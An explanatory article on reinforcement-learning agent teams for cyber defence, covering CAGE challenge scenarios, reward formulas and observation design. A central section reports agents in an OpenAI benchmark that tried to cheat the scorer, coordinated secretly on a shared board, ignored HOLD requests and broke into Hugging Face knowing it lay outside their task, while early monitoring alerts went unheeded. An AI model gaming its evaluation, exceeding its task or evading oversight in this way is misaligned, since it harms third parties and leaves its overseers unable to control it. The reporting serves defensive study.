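# Teams of autonomous agents for cyber defence, and the difficulty of specifying what they observe and what they are rewarded for

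## What a team of defending agents is, and how its task is written down

Autonomous cyber defence is the use of software agents to respond to an ongoing intrusion into a computer network without waiting for a person to approve each step. An agent is a program that receives information about the network, chooses an action and carries it out. It might kill a malicious process, close a firewall between two parts of the network, or wipe a computer and restore it from a clean image. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines the field as the automation of incident response, which separates it from systems that find and patch software flaws before an attack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology sorts security work into six stages: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Patching before an attack belongs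 to the first three. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024) points out that the training environments for defending agents offer actions from the last three.

Companies already automate some responses with playbooks, fixed scripts that isolate or reimage a machine when a known signature appears, with no human involved. Researchers aim to build agents that work out their own responses, mostly through reinforcement learning. In this form of trial-and-error training, the program tries actions, receives a number after each, and shifts towards actions that lead to a higher total. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning. The evidence that such a defender could work comes almost entirely from simulators and small testbeds.

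A team is several such agents on one network, each responsible for part of it. Mavroudis, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications*, say a team is worth the extra effort when the network is too large for one agent to take in, when link failures may split the network, or when the defence must continue after some agents fail. Attackers may also act in groups. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, list coordinated swarm attacks among the threats they expect from AI agents that communicate freely with one another.

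Whoever builds a team has to specify what each agent observes and what numerical reward it receives. In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a paper that grew out of a workshop of 25 specialists, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) argue that the hard part is putting a particular defence problem into the form that reinforcement learning requires, and that the learning algorithms are not the main bottleneck. They build training environments, so they might be expected to hold this view, but the history of the field tends to support it.

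### From detection games to the CAGE challenges

The idea of treating network defence as a game between two sides is about twenty years old. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues trace it to work such as *An Intrusion Detection Game with Limited Observations*, which set a defender with a partial view of system events against an attacker who adapts. Other studies of the 2000s applied reinforcement learning to spotting attacks in sequences of system calls, the requests that programs make to an operating system. Judging by the titles, the aim was mostly to detect attacks rather than to decide how to respond to them.

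NATO started a research group on the subject, IST-152, in September 2016. Its members came from 11 countries, according to *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (2019). *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018) sets out the group's reasoning. It considers a single vehicle, vessel or drone whose computers an enemy has already penetrated. The enemy is jamming the vehicle's radio, or the vehicle is keeping radio silence, so nobody at a central site can collect its logs and send back instructions. The crew, if there is one, has no time to defend the computers and probably lacks the skills. The defending agent therefore has to run on board.

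Kott and colleagues acknowledged that the agent may delete or quarantine software, and that its developers cannot guarantee it will not break a friendly computer in the process. They treated this as a risk to weigh against the damage the enemy would do if the agent did not act, and anyone who writes a reward function for a defending agent has to put numbers on the same trade-off. Their design allowed for agents that collaborate, and *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron, Pihelgas and Panico, 2018) reviewed what a multi-agent version would involve. The group produced an architecture and a roadmap, and reported that no agent with the abilities it described yet existed.

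Since 2021 the most used place to train defending agents has been the Cyber Operations Research Gym (CybORG), a simulator. The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence-research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, uses it to run public contests called the CAGE challenges. TTCP released the first in August 2021 and the second in April 2022. Both use the same corporate network, as *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024) notes, but the second gives both sides more actions. Challenge 3, in September 2022, moved to a network of drones and required several defenders at once. Challenge 4 (CAGE 4), released on 20 February 2024, returned to an enterprise network but kept the team of defenders. According to *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for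 Autonomous Cyber Defence*, by Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, the organisers did this because single agents had proved useful but scaled badly to large enterprise networks.

### One small network

The second challenge uses a small network of three subnets (groups of machines behind a common boundary), described in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023). The first subnet holds user machines, the second holds the servers that support them, and the third holds the operational machines, including the server that keeps a factory running. The attacker is called the red agent and the defender is called the blue agent. Red starts with root access, meaning full administrative rights, on one user machine, and its target is the operational server. To take over each further machine, red must find it, learn which services it runs, exploit a weakness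 in one of them and raise its own access to root. On the operational server, red can then take the action Impact, which disrupts the factory.

Blue has 145 actions. Two need no target, and the rest come from eleven commands that blue can aim at any of 13 machines. Monitor checks the whole network for signs of trouble, and Analyse looks closely at one machine. Eight commands set up decoys, which are fake services that slow red down. Remove only removes red from a machine if red has not gained root access there, while Restore works even if it has.

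At every time step blue receives an observation, picks one action and gets a reward:

reward = −0.1 × (user machines under red's control − 1) − (servers under red's control) − (1 if blue used Restore) − (10 if red hit the operational server)

The first bracket includes "− 1" because blue can never clear the machine where red starts. Since every term is a penalty, the best possible total is zero. An episode is one run of the simulation, here 30, 50 or 100 steps, after which everything resets. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it has observed, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward over an episode.

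Even this small formula rewards blue for behaviour that perhaps nobody intended. Blue loses one point when it restores a server and one point for every step that red stays on it, so Restore makes up for its penalty almost at once. On a user machine, Restore takes ten steps to break even if red doesn't spread from there. With fewer than ten steps left in the episode, blue therefore scores better by leaving red on that machine. A real network has no last step, so this tactic is purely a result of where the simulation stops.

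The green agents are the ordinary users. They do nothing hostile, but they need the network to work. Hicks and colleagues warn that a blue agent trained without them may learn a successful defence that disrupts normal traffic.

### The mathematics, for one agent and then for several

The standard model behind this loop is the Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ):

- S is the set of states. A state is a full description of the network at one moment: every process, file, connection and foothold.
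- A is the set of actions.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the network will be in state s′ at the next step if it is in state s now and the agent takes action a.
- R is the reward function, which gives a number for the step from s to s′ under action a.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they lie.

The quantity to maximise is the return, the discounted sum of rewards after time t:

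Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a penalty a hundred steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight. With γ at 0.9 it keeps almost none, so an agent trained with that value has little incentive to stop a slow intruder. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected return. This formulation assumes the Markov property, which means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

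No defender knows the state of the network, so the partially observable version of the model adds a set of possible observations, Ω, and a function O(o | s, a), which gives the probability of receiving observation o in state s after action a. The policy must choose actions based on observations, and a single observation is seldom enough to identify the state. A machine that raises no alert may be clean, or red may be on it undetected. An alert from a neighbouring machine ten steps earlier would change the probability of each, which is why Mavroudis and colleagues advise designers to consider giving such agents a memory.

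For a team the usual model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Its tuple is (I, S, {Aᵢ}, P, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, γ):

- I = {1, …, n} is the set of agents.
- S is still one set of states, for the whole network.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. The choices of all agents at one step form the joint action **a** = (a₁, …, aₙ).
- P(s′ | s, **a**) gives the next state's probability under the joint action, so what one agent's action achieves can depend on what the others do.
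- R(s, **a**, s′) is a single number, and every agent receives the same one.
- Ωᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive, and O(o₁, …, oₙ | s, **a**) is the probability that the agents receive that particular combination.
- γ is the discount factor, as before.

Each agent i has its own policy πᵢ, which chooses its action aᵢ based on what that agent has observed so far. The task is to find the set of policies (π₁, …, πₙ) with the highest expected return. A single central policy could choose the joint action instead, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents: five agents with 145 actions each would have about 64 billion. Separate policies avoid this problem, but each agent then sees only its own part of the network while receiving a reward that depends on what all the agents do.

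Red does not appear in the tuple because Mavroudis and colleagues treat it as part of the environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Palmer, Parry and colleagues, 2024) describes the more general model, the partially observable Markov game, in which every player has its own reward function. A Dec-POMDP is the special case where all the rewards are identical, and moving red into the environment reduces the game to that case. P therefore includes red's strategy and the green users' habits. If the attacker changes, P changes too, so a team trained against one attacker has, strictly speaking, learned a different task from the one it would face against a new attacker.

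Authors do not always use the labels strictly. *Towards a Multi-Agent Simulation of Cyber-attackers and Cyber-defenders Battles* (Soulé, Jamont and colleagues, 2025) models attackers and defenders together and calls the model a Dec-POMDP, but its reward function returns two numbers, one for each side. By Palmer and colleagues' definition, that is a Markov game. It helps to check who receives which reward before relying on a paper's label.

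### Why chess fits and a network does not

Chess fits this form easily. The state is the position on the board plus a few facts, such as who may still castle, and both players see all of it. The actions are the legal moves, each turn is a step, and the game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, which is easy to express as a number.

As Hicks and colleagues note, the disk of one workstation may hold a terabyte of state. The rest of the network's state is spread across many devices. No algorithm can take in that much, so someone has to choose a summary for the agents to observe. A network also has no turns. Hundreds of processes run at once on each machine, and packets arrive late or out of order between devices that share no clock. The designer has to divide this activity into steps, and how they do so matters because the discount factor and a fixed episode length both usually rely on every step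 taking the same amount of real time.

Cyber defence has no final victory for either side. A defender that has removed an intruder must still protect the network while people use it for work. Without a final victory to reward, the designer has to build a score from partial harms, such as lost machines and interrupted work, and decide how to weigh them against each other. Oesch and colleagues go further and argue that defence is not a single game, because organisations protect different things and attackers keep trying to change the rules. *Prospective Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Active Cyber Defence* (2021) makes a similar point about an attacker moving through a network, where the two sides win in different ways and under different rules, and the attacker has not agreed to follow the defender's.

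DeepMind's agents beat expert players at StarCraft, a video game with hidden opponents and no turns, whose space of possibilities Oesch and colleagues put at about 10²⁶. Reinforcement learning can therefore work despite size, speed and a partial view. But StarCraft has fixed rules and a winner, which a network lacks. Without a definition of winning, it is hard to say what the defender's task is, and the defender's poor view of the network makes that task hard to learn.

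### The CAGE 4 scenario

CAGE 4 is one concrete answer to these questions, and most research on defending teams uses it. In its scenario, a country called Florin flies drones along its border, and its neighbour Guilder attacks the base that coordinates them. The network consists of four smaller networks connected through the internet. Deployed networks A and B each have a restricted zone and an operational zone. The headquarters network has a public access zone, an admin zone and an office zone. The contractor network has one zone, for controlling the drones.

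Of the five blue agents, four guard one zone each in the deployed networks, and the fifth guards all three zones at headquarters. Red starts on a random machine in the contractor network, which no blue agent defends and from which blue can never evict red. Red can have one agent in each zone, and each agent can hold several machines. Every machine also has a green agent, which represents a user and either works locally or tries to reach a service elsewhere. A new red agent may appear inside a defended zone when a green agent opens a phishing email or connects to a service that red has compromised. The blue team loses points when a green agent's work fails, when a green agent uses a compromised service, and when red carries out the Impact action.

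The simulator regenerates the zones at the start of each episode, with 1 to 6 servers and 3 to 10 user machines in each, so the seven defended zones together hold between 28 and 112 machines. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) points out that earlier solutions that depended on a fixed list of machines therefore no longer work.

An episode lasts 500 steps and passes through three mission phases. In phase 1, every zone's work has the same low priority. In phase 2A, the work in deployed network A becomes urgent, and a new communication policy cuts operational zone A off from every other zone and lets restricted zone A communicate only with headquarters. Phase 2B makes the same changes for network B. Some connections allowed in one phase therefore violate the policy in the next. Each blue agent observes the intended policy, the actual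 firewall settings and alerts from its own zones. Some agents can also send each other 8-bit messages.

Actions take time, and the times differ:

| Side | Action | What it does | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Monitor | Collects alerts; runs by default | 1 |
| Blue | Analyse | Looks for malware on one machine | 2 |
| Blue | DeployDecoy | Sets up a fake service | 2 |
| Blue | Remove | Stops processes that Monitor has flagged | 3 |
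| Blue | Restore | Returns a machine to a clean image; it is out of service meanwhile | 5 |
| Blue | BlockTraffic, AllowTraffic | Closes or opens the firewall to a zone | 1 |
| Red | DiscoverRemoteSystems | Finds machines in a zone | 1 |
| Red | AggressiveServiceDiscovery | Finds a machine's services; 75% chance of an alert | 1 |
| Red | StealthServiceDiscovery | The same, with a 25% chance of an alert | 3 |
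| Red | Exploit Network Services | Breaks into a machine through a service | 4 |
| Red | PrivilegeEscalate | Gains root on a machine | 2 |
| Red | Impact | Stops the operational service | 2 |
| Red | DegradeServices | Makes green's work on a machine fail more often | 2 |
| Red | DiscoverDeception | Tests whether a service is a decoy | 2 |
| Red | Withdraw | Leaves a machine | 1 |
| Green | Local work, service access | Ordinary use; 1% chance of a false alert | 1 |
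| All | Sleep | Nothing | 1 |

The durations leave blue little time to spare. If all its actions succeed, red needs nine steps to get from a known address to a completed Impact: one to find the services, four to break in, two to reach root and two for Impact. A blue agent takes seven steps to analyse a machine and then restore it. If it does this in response to a false alert, red has had seven of the nine steps it needs on a neighbouring machine.

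Action durations also complicate the model in which every agent acts at every step. Under the challenge's rules, an agent must wait until its action has finished and cannot cancel it. Rice and colleagues, who confirmed the blue durations in the code, found that the simulator drops any order that reaches a busy agent, without queuing it or returning an error. Whether an agent is busy is thus part of the state, but the documented observation does not include it. An agent built on that observation has to count its own steps, or some of its orders will be dropped.

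## Stating what the team must stop, and how fast

CAGE 4 comes with a specified attacker, but anyone building a team for a real network has to decide which attacker it should be able to stop and how quickly. That choice determines what the team will learn.

Since November 2025, three attacks have been reported in which AI agents did much of the work. The evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

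### The attack on Hugging Face

The best documented of the three is also the oddest, because nobody ordered it. In July 2026 OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. The benchmark's authors estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and many agents given such tasks tried to cheat the scoring program. Some found that they could leave messages for each other on a shared internal server. They went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for clues about how the scoring worked.

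Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, using the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Two of them work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI gave them access and could remove non-public details from their report. The three counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

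On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others. At about 04:40 UTC on Saturday 11 July, the same agent read files on a Hugging Face server, and at around 16:00 another agent was running its own code there. By the next morning the agents had spread much further. OpenAI's August technical report lists code execution on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, administrator-level access to one cluster of machines, and the download of four private code repositories. According to *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents reached only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the benchmarks.

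Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, which skybrian (2026) quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents spent roughly two and a half days of that time inside the company's infrastructure. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or just over five a minute (noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*). Hugging Face could only count the actions it recovered, so the true rate was probably higher.

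Hugging Face noticed the compromise when a language model that sorts its security logs correlated several signals, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company then used language-model agents to analyse the attack log, which took hours instead of the usual days. Safety filters on the commercial models it tried first had blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, and it advises other defenders to have a model they can run themselves ready before an incident.

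Two events ended the attack, and the defenders caused only one of them. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them, but do not know which. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Some of them took the lockout for a temporary fault and waited for it to pass.

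OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the shared server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the server offline, but it resumed the tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI next detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended. As Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

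### Two espionage campaigns

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported an espionage campaign in November 2025. A Chinese state-backed group targeted 30 organisations, according to CryptoSlate's *How Anthropic stopped AI agents working for Chinese state-sponsored spy campaign*. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a framework, a program built around the model, that sent Claude a series of requests, adapting each to what the earlier ones had found. Under human supervision, it progressed from exploring a network to copying data out of it. Because the attackers were using Anthropic's own model, the company could study the volume and tempo of their requests and cut off their access. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first 'near-autonomous' AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that Anthropic stopped the campaign, and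 that researchers thought it had still required significant human work.

The attackers in the Taiwan case used open-source models, so there was no such provider to notice them. Nearly everything known about this campaign comes from Dream, an Israeli security company, and its figures are a vendor's claims. Dream found an online archive of about 1,400 files that the attackers had left behind. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* describes 12 waves of attack over roughly four days in early July 2026, each using up to eight sub-agents. Dream says the attackers broke into 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, reports Dream's further claim that they moved on to a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. CyberScoop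 says more mildly that the framework scanned those organisations for weaknesses.

The headlines also differ on whether the attack was fully or nearly autonomous. Dream's text supports "nearly", since it describes careful adjustment of the framework to its task. SecurityBuzz's *AI Agents Autonomously Breached Taiwan Government Networks in Four Days* reports that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed a "hybrid AI-assisted campaign" of foreign origin, which fits this reading and gives the story some support from outside Dream. CyberScoop's account does not mention any defender noticing the attack while it was under way, or explain why it ended.

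Such attacks were still rare in early 2026. TrendAI's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026), another vendor's survey, covers state-aligned attackers in the first half of the year and picks out one case in which a single AI agent explored a network and moved through it on its own.

### Coordinated, or only running in parallel

Fetterman (2026), writing for the security company Cisco Talos in *The Great Escape*, defines a swarm by whether its agents coordinate towards a shared objective, and sets no minimum number of agents. A practical test is whether one agent's discovery changes what the others do.

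The agents in the Hugging Face attack coordinated through a shared board. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board were working on Hugging Face before one of them confirmed that it could read files there. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active at the time soon joined in. Coordinating agents assigned the others to separate "lanes". One agent had sent hundreds of assignments during earlier work on the board, and when Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores because the results would be useful to the rest.

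The coordination was often poor. Agents announced a HOLD when they wanted something left alone, and others ignored it. One agent invited vetoes on a risky plan, waited about 40 seconds and went ahead. Wijk and colleagues could not determine how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. The agents never found the general way to cheat they were looking for. The investigators also relied on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they warn that this may have exaggerated how well organised the attackers were. The basic finding still seems sound, since it is based on who posted what and when.

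The evidence shows that the espionage campaigns were organised more simply. In the Taiwan case, each sub-agent worked on its own target or technique under one controlling program. Dream credits the framework with well-tuned coordination, but CyberScoop's account does not describe any sub-agent changing course because of what another had found. The campaign that Anthropic reported also ran through a central framework. On this evidence, only the attack on Hugging Face was carried out by an attacking swarm, in the sense of many agents that share what they find.

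A defender should care whether the attacking agents share their discoveries. If they only run in parallel, blocking one technique may stop one agent and leave the rest unaffected. If they share discoveries, hundreds of agents can be using a single leaked password within hours, but withdrawing that password also stops all of them at once. Extra agents also cost money. Fetterman quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who points out that four agents that finish in half the time cost twice as much. An attacker has reason to pay for a swarm when the work divides well and speed is worth the price.

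### What a delay costs

Suppose that every compromised host yields one more every ten minutes. Starting from one host, the number after t minutes is

N(t) = 2^(t/10)

A response after ten minutes meets two compromised hosts. A response after an hour meets 64.

This assumes that the attacker never fails, that each new host is as useful to it as the last, and that it works on all of them at once. It also assumes an endless supply of fresh targets. On a real network the agents will increasingly pick machines that the attacker already holds. If they choose at random among K machines, a standard correction is the logistic curve:

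N(t) = K / (1 + (K − 1) × 2^(−t/10))

The table compares the two for K = 112, the most machines that CAGE 4's defended zones can hold.

| Minutes before the response | Hosts, pure doubling | Hosts, random targets among 112 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 | 8 | 8 |
| 60 | 64 | 41 |
| 90 | 512 | 92 |

The correction makes almost no difference in the first half hour, when a quick response is most valuable. After an hour, the attacker holds 23 fewer hosts because of wasted effort. Agents can avoid most of this waste by telling each other which machines they hold, which moves the attack from the right-hand column towards the middle one until the network runs out of machines.

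Under the same assumptions, blue should aim to clean each host within ten minutes of its compromise, before the intruder can use it to compromise another, so that the attack dies out. If cleaning takes between ten and twenty minutes, each host is used to compromise one more before blue cleans it, and the intruder keeps moving around the network indefinitely. If cleaning takes more than twenty minutes, the attack grows.

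Blue also has to find the compromised hosts. Suppose it cleans nine in ten almost at once but never notices the tenth. Each unnoticed host compromises another every ten minutes, and Blue misses a tenth of those too, so the number of unnoticed hosts grows by 10 per cent every ten minutes on average. It doubles in about 73 minutes instead of ten. Fast agents with imperfect detection would therefore not end this attack, but they would give people an hour or so to look for what the agents had missed.

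By this reasoning, a team facing eight attacking agents that share credentials within a minute might be required to clean or cut off nine hosts in ten within five minutes, at any hour, while interrupting no more than a stated amount of ordinary work. The numbers are illustrative, but a requirement in this form is useful because someone can test whether a team meets it.

CAGE 4 does not test a team against a swarm whose conquests double. Red's single agent in a zone takes one action at a time, so the number of hosts it controls there grows roughly linearly. A team that does well in CAGE 4 has coped with a few attackers at a time, which is weak evidence about how it would cope with a swarm.

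The Hugging Face attack also doesn't show that defenders must respond within ten minutes, because more than eleven hours passed between the first file the agents read and the first code they ran. Someone woken by an alarm at 04:40 would have had most of a day to act. Hugging Face seems to have drawn a similar lesson, since its improvements include an alert that reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. However, nobody had designed these agents to attack Hugging Face, and they had to discover their methods as they went. Attackers with tools and infrastructure already prepared could move much faster, though none of the three cases includes a measured rate of spread from host to host.

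### How a team could answer

An agent that runs on or near a machine can detect an attack locally by watching the machine's processes, and it can act even when the link to headquarters is down. This is the best reason to have several agents. But an attack spread over many machines may leave only faint traces on each, and Hugging Face recognised its intrusion by combining such traces. A central log store can combine them more simply than a team of agents that has to exchange messages. Fixed rules can also do some of the detection. Elastic, which sells detection software, claims that its existing rules already watch for the types of behaviour seen at each stage of the Hugging Face attack. That may be true, but Elastic made the claim after the attack, and a busy security team can still overlook a correct alert. Responders may also investigate an alert without stopping the activity, as OpenAI's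 did when they let the run continue.

*Warn the others.* A warning is useful if it changes what the receivers do before red reaches them. They might watch for a particular account or refuse connections from a particular machine. If every agent can reach a central server, the server can warn them all, and direct messages between agents add little. Direct messages become valuable when the network has split and some agents can reach only their neighbours.

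Anyone could post under any name on the attackers' message board, and on 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action. Agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed message apparently without checking the signature. A defending team would need to verify messages from the start, because an intruder who can forge a warning can make the defenders shut down their own network.

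To contain a doubling attack, blue has to act on machines that are still clean, typically by closing the boundary around them. A CAGE 4 zone holds at most 16 machines, so if blue seals a zone in time, the attack in the example cannot spread beyond those 16. Much of this can be done without agents. Administrators can divide the network and limit each account's rights long before any attack, and a fixed rule can close a boundary when an alarm goes off. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the Hugging Face attacker used familiar moves, despite its new speed and autonomy, so the remedy is still minimal access rights, credentials that expire quickly, and monitoring of the accounts that machines use.

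Withdrawing a stolen credential is also best done centrally, because a single order works against every attacker that depends on that credential. Local agents are more useful when the choice depends on circumstances that a general rule cannot anticipate, such as whether the machine to be cut off is running something urgent. Even then, they need to agree on who decides, or one agent may reopen a connection that another has just closed, much as the attacking agents overwrote each other's work.

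Defenders can place decoys to waste an attacker's time and reveal the attacker's presence, since ordinary users have no reason to touch them. If the attacker is a swarm whose agents share what they learn, all of them can avoid a decoy once one recognises it, but if the first agent is fooled, its mistake may spread just as widely.

There is some evidence that a swarm can be misled in this way. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents in the OpenAI tests had worked out how to produce the secret codes that would have earned them full marks. They did not submit the codes because they had concluded from the benchmark's paper that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI had never switched on. The episode suggests that a false belief can waste a lot of time for attackers who trust one another's reports,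 but nobody had planted this one, so it does not show that defenders could do the same deliberately.

Administrators can set out decoys in advance according to a fixed plan. A team might do better by moving them as red moves, but only if blue can place new decoys faster than red can recognise them. In CAGE 4, the DeployDecoy and DiscoverDeception actions each take two steps, so neither side has the advantage.

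In CAGE 4, one blue agent needs 25 steps to restore five machines, while five agents restoring one machine each need only five steps. The team is faster because the simulator lets each agent do only one thing at a time. A central system that reinstalls machines from clean images can restore many at once. Deciding the order of the restores is harder. If blue restores a machine while red still holds a valid password for it, red can return. If several agents restore their servers at the same time, they may cause the outage they were supposed to prevent. To avoid both mistakes, either someone has to see the whole network or the agents have to tell each other what they are about to do.

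Hugging Face relied mostly on central measures. It closed the attackers' entry route, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules for what may run on its clusters. It had people who could give these orders and working connections. The case for a team of agents is stronger where those connections have failed, as on Kott and colleagues' vehicle without a radio link.

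### Whether defenders need offensive skill

Some people conclude from these attacks that defending agents should also learn how to attack. SecurityBuzz reports that security researchers argue defenders need the same adaptive tools that attackers have. One good reason is that an agent that can work out how it would attack from a given machine can predict where red will go next and block that path first. Training also requires a capable opponent, because a blue team that has practised only against a weak, predictable red may fail against a better one. And when commercial models refused to analyse the attack on Hugging Face, the company needed a model that would handle real attack commands.

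These reasons do not all support the same kind of agent. A model that investigates attacks has to understand attack commands, but it does not need permission to run them. A strong red agent can stay in the training environment. The deployed defender needs offensive knowledge only to predict red's next move, and even then it can use a map of the routes through its own network without being able to exploit them.

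The Hugging Face attack is a reason for caution. OpenAI was testing its models' offensive skills for a defensive purpose, so that it could design suitable safeguards. Schneier compares the result with the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped from the lab, and asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under US computer-crime law. The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task but joined it anyway, partly because it would help the other agents. A defending team would also consist of agents trained to cooperate. If they had offensive skills as well, one agent's bad decision could spread through the team in a similar way.

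Striking back at the attacker would be riskier still. The agents launched much of their attack from a computing environment that an uninvolved customer was renting from Modal, a cloud company. A counterattack would have hit that customer. Hugging Face instead contacted Modal, which cut off the agents' access.

The most defensible compromise is to give the offensive skill to red agents and keep them inside an isolated training environment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be in one too, but they were using real exploits against real software. In a simulator such as CybORG, an exploit is an action that succeeds or fails according to the simulator's rules, so a red agent trained there learns nothing it could run against a real machine.

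## Choosing what each agent observes

A team that has to clean a host within minutes must first find out which hosts the intruder controls, and no tool on a real network reports that with certainty. The designer has to decide which traces of the intruder each agent receives and in what form.

The complete state of the network is too large to serve as an input, and it changes constantly. If a program copied every disk and every device's memory, the first copies would be out of date before it finished the last. An intruder with root access can also hide part of the state by deleting log entries and disguising its processes. Even in CAGE 4, red's slow scan raises an alert only one time in four, and an attack that starts and finishes within a single time step may never appear in an observation.

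A simulator avoids these difficulties because it records every host that red controls, and a designer can simply pass that record to the agent. Hicks and colleagues call such inputs "magic" observations, because no real monitoring tool could supply them. A policy that relies on them lacks the inputs it needs outside the simulator. Participants in their workshop also complained repeatedly of the opposite problem, inputs compressed into so few bits that the agent has less information than a human operator would.

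Ideally, an agent's current observation would contain everything from the past that matters for its next decision, so the agent would not need to remember earlier observations. Hicks and colleagues advise designers to get as close to this form of the Markov property as they can, using any data a defender could reasonably have.

### Two networks reduced to vectors

CAGE 2's standard observation is 52 bits long, with four bits for each of the network's 13 hosts. Two bits record the latest activity that blue noticed on the host (none, a scan or an exploit), and the other two record red's apparent level of access (none, user, root or unknown). Each host can therefore appear in 12 ways and the whole network in 12¹³, or about 100 trillion. That is too many observations to list with the best action for each, so most learned defenders use a neural network, which can treat similar observations alike.

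In this format, a bit's position determines what it means. The first four bits always describe the same host, and the neural network learns separate weights for each position. If an administrator adds a machine, the vector no longer fits the network's input.

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic in Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Wang and Dechene, 2024) describes how CybORG first produces a dictionary for each agent in CAGE 4, with details of the subnets, processes and systems of the hosts in the agent's own zones. A standard wrapper then reduces the dictionary to the vector documented in TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*. Zones change size between episodes, so the vector reserves space for the largest possible zone. It has 92 entries for each of the four agents with one zone, and 210 for the headquarters agent, which has three.

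| Field | Entries, one zone | Entries, headquarters | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission phase | 1 | 1 | 0, 1 or 2, for phases 1, 2A and 2B |
| Zone identity | 9 | 27 | 1 in the position of the zone described, 0 elsewhere |
| Firewall | 9 | 27 | 1 for each zone that the firewall now blocks |
| Communication policy | 9 | 27 | 1 for each zone that the firewall ought to block |
| Process alerts | 16 | 48 | 1 for each host with a suspicious process |
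| Connection alerts | 16 | 48 | 1 for each host with a suspicious connection |
| Messages | 32 | 32 | Four 8-bit messages from the other agents |
| Total | 92 | 210 | |

For an agent with one zone, the nine identity entries never change, and the nine policy entries depend only on the mission phase, which the agent already receives. The policy entries are still convenient because the agent does not have to memorise the policy tables, and any difference between the policy and firewall entries shows that a connection is wrongly open or closed.

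Only 32 of the 92 entries describe hosts. A zone may contain as few as four hosts, and the wrapper fills the unused slots with zeros, so an empty slot looks the same as a host without alerts.

The vector also drops some information that the agent spent time getting. Analyse returns details of suspicious files, but the documented vector has no field for files. An alert from a decoy service is almost proof of red's presence, yet it is recorded in the same entries as false alarms. The vector doesn't show whether the last order succeeded or whether the agent is still carrying it out. Hicks and colleagues warn that an action without visible consequences gives the agent nothing to learn from and adds noise to its training.

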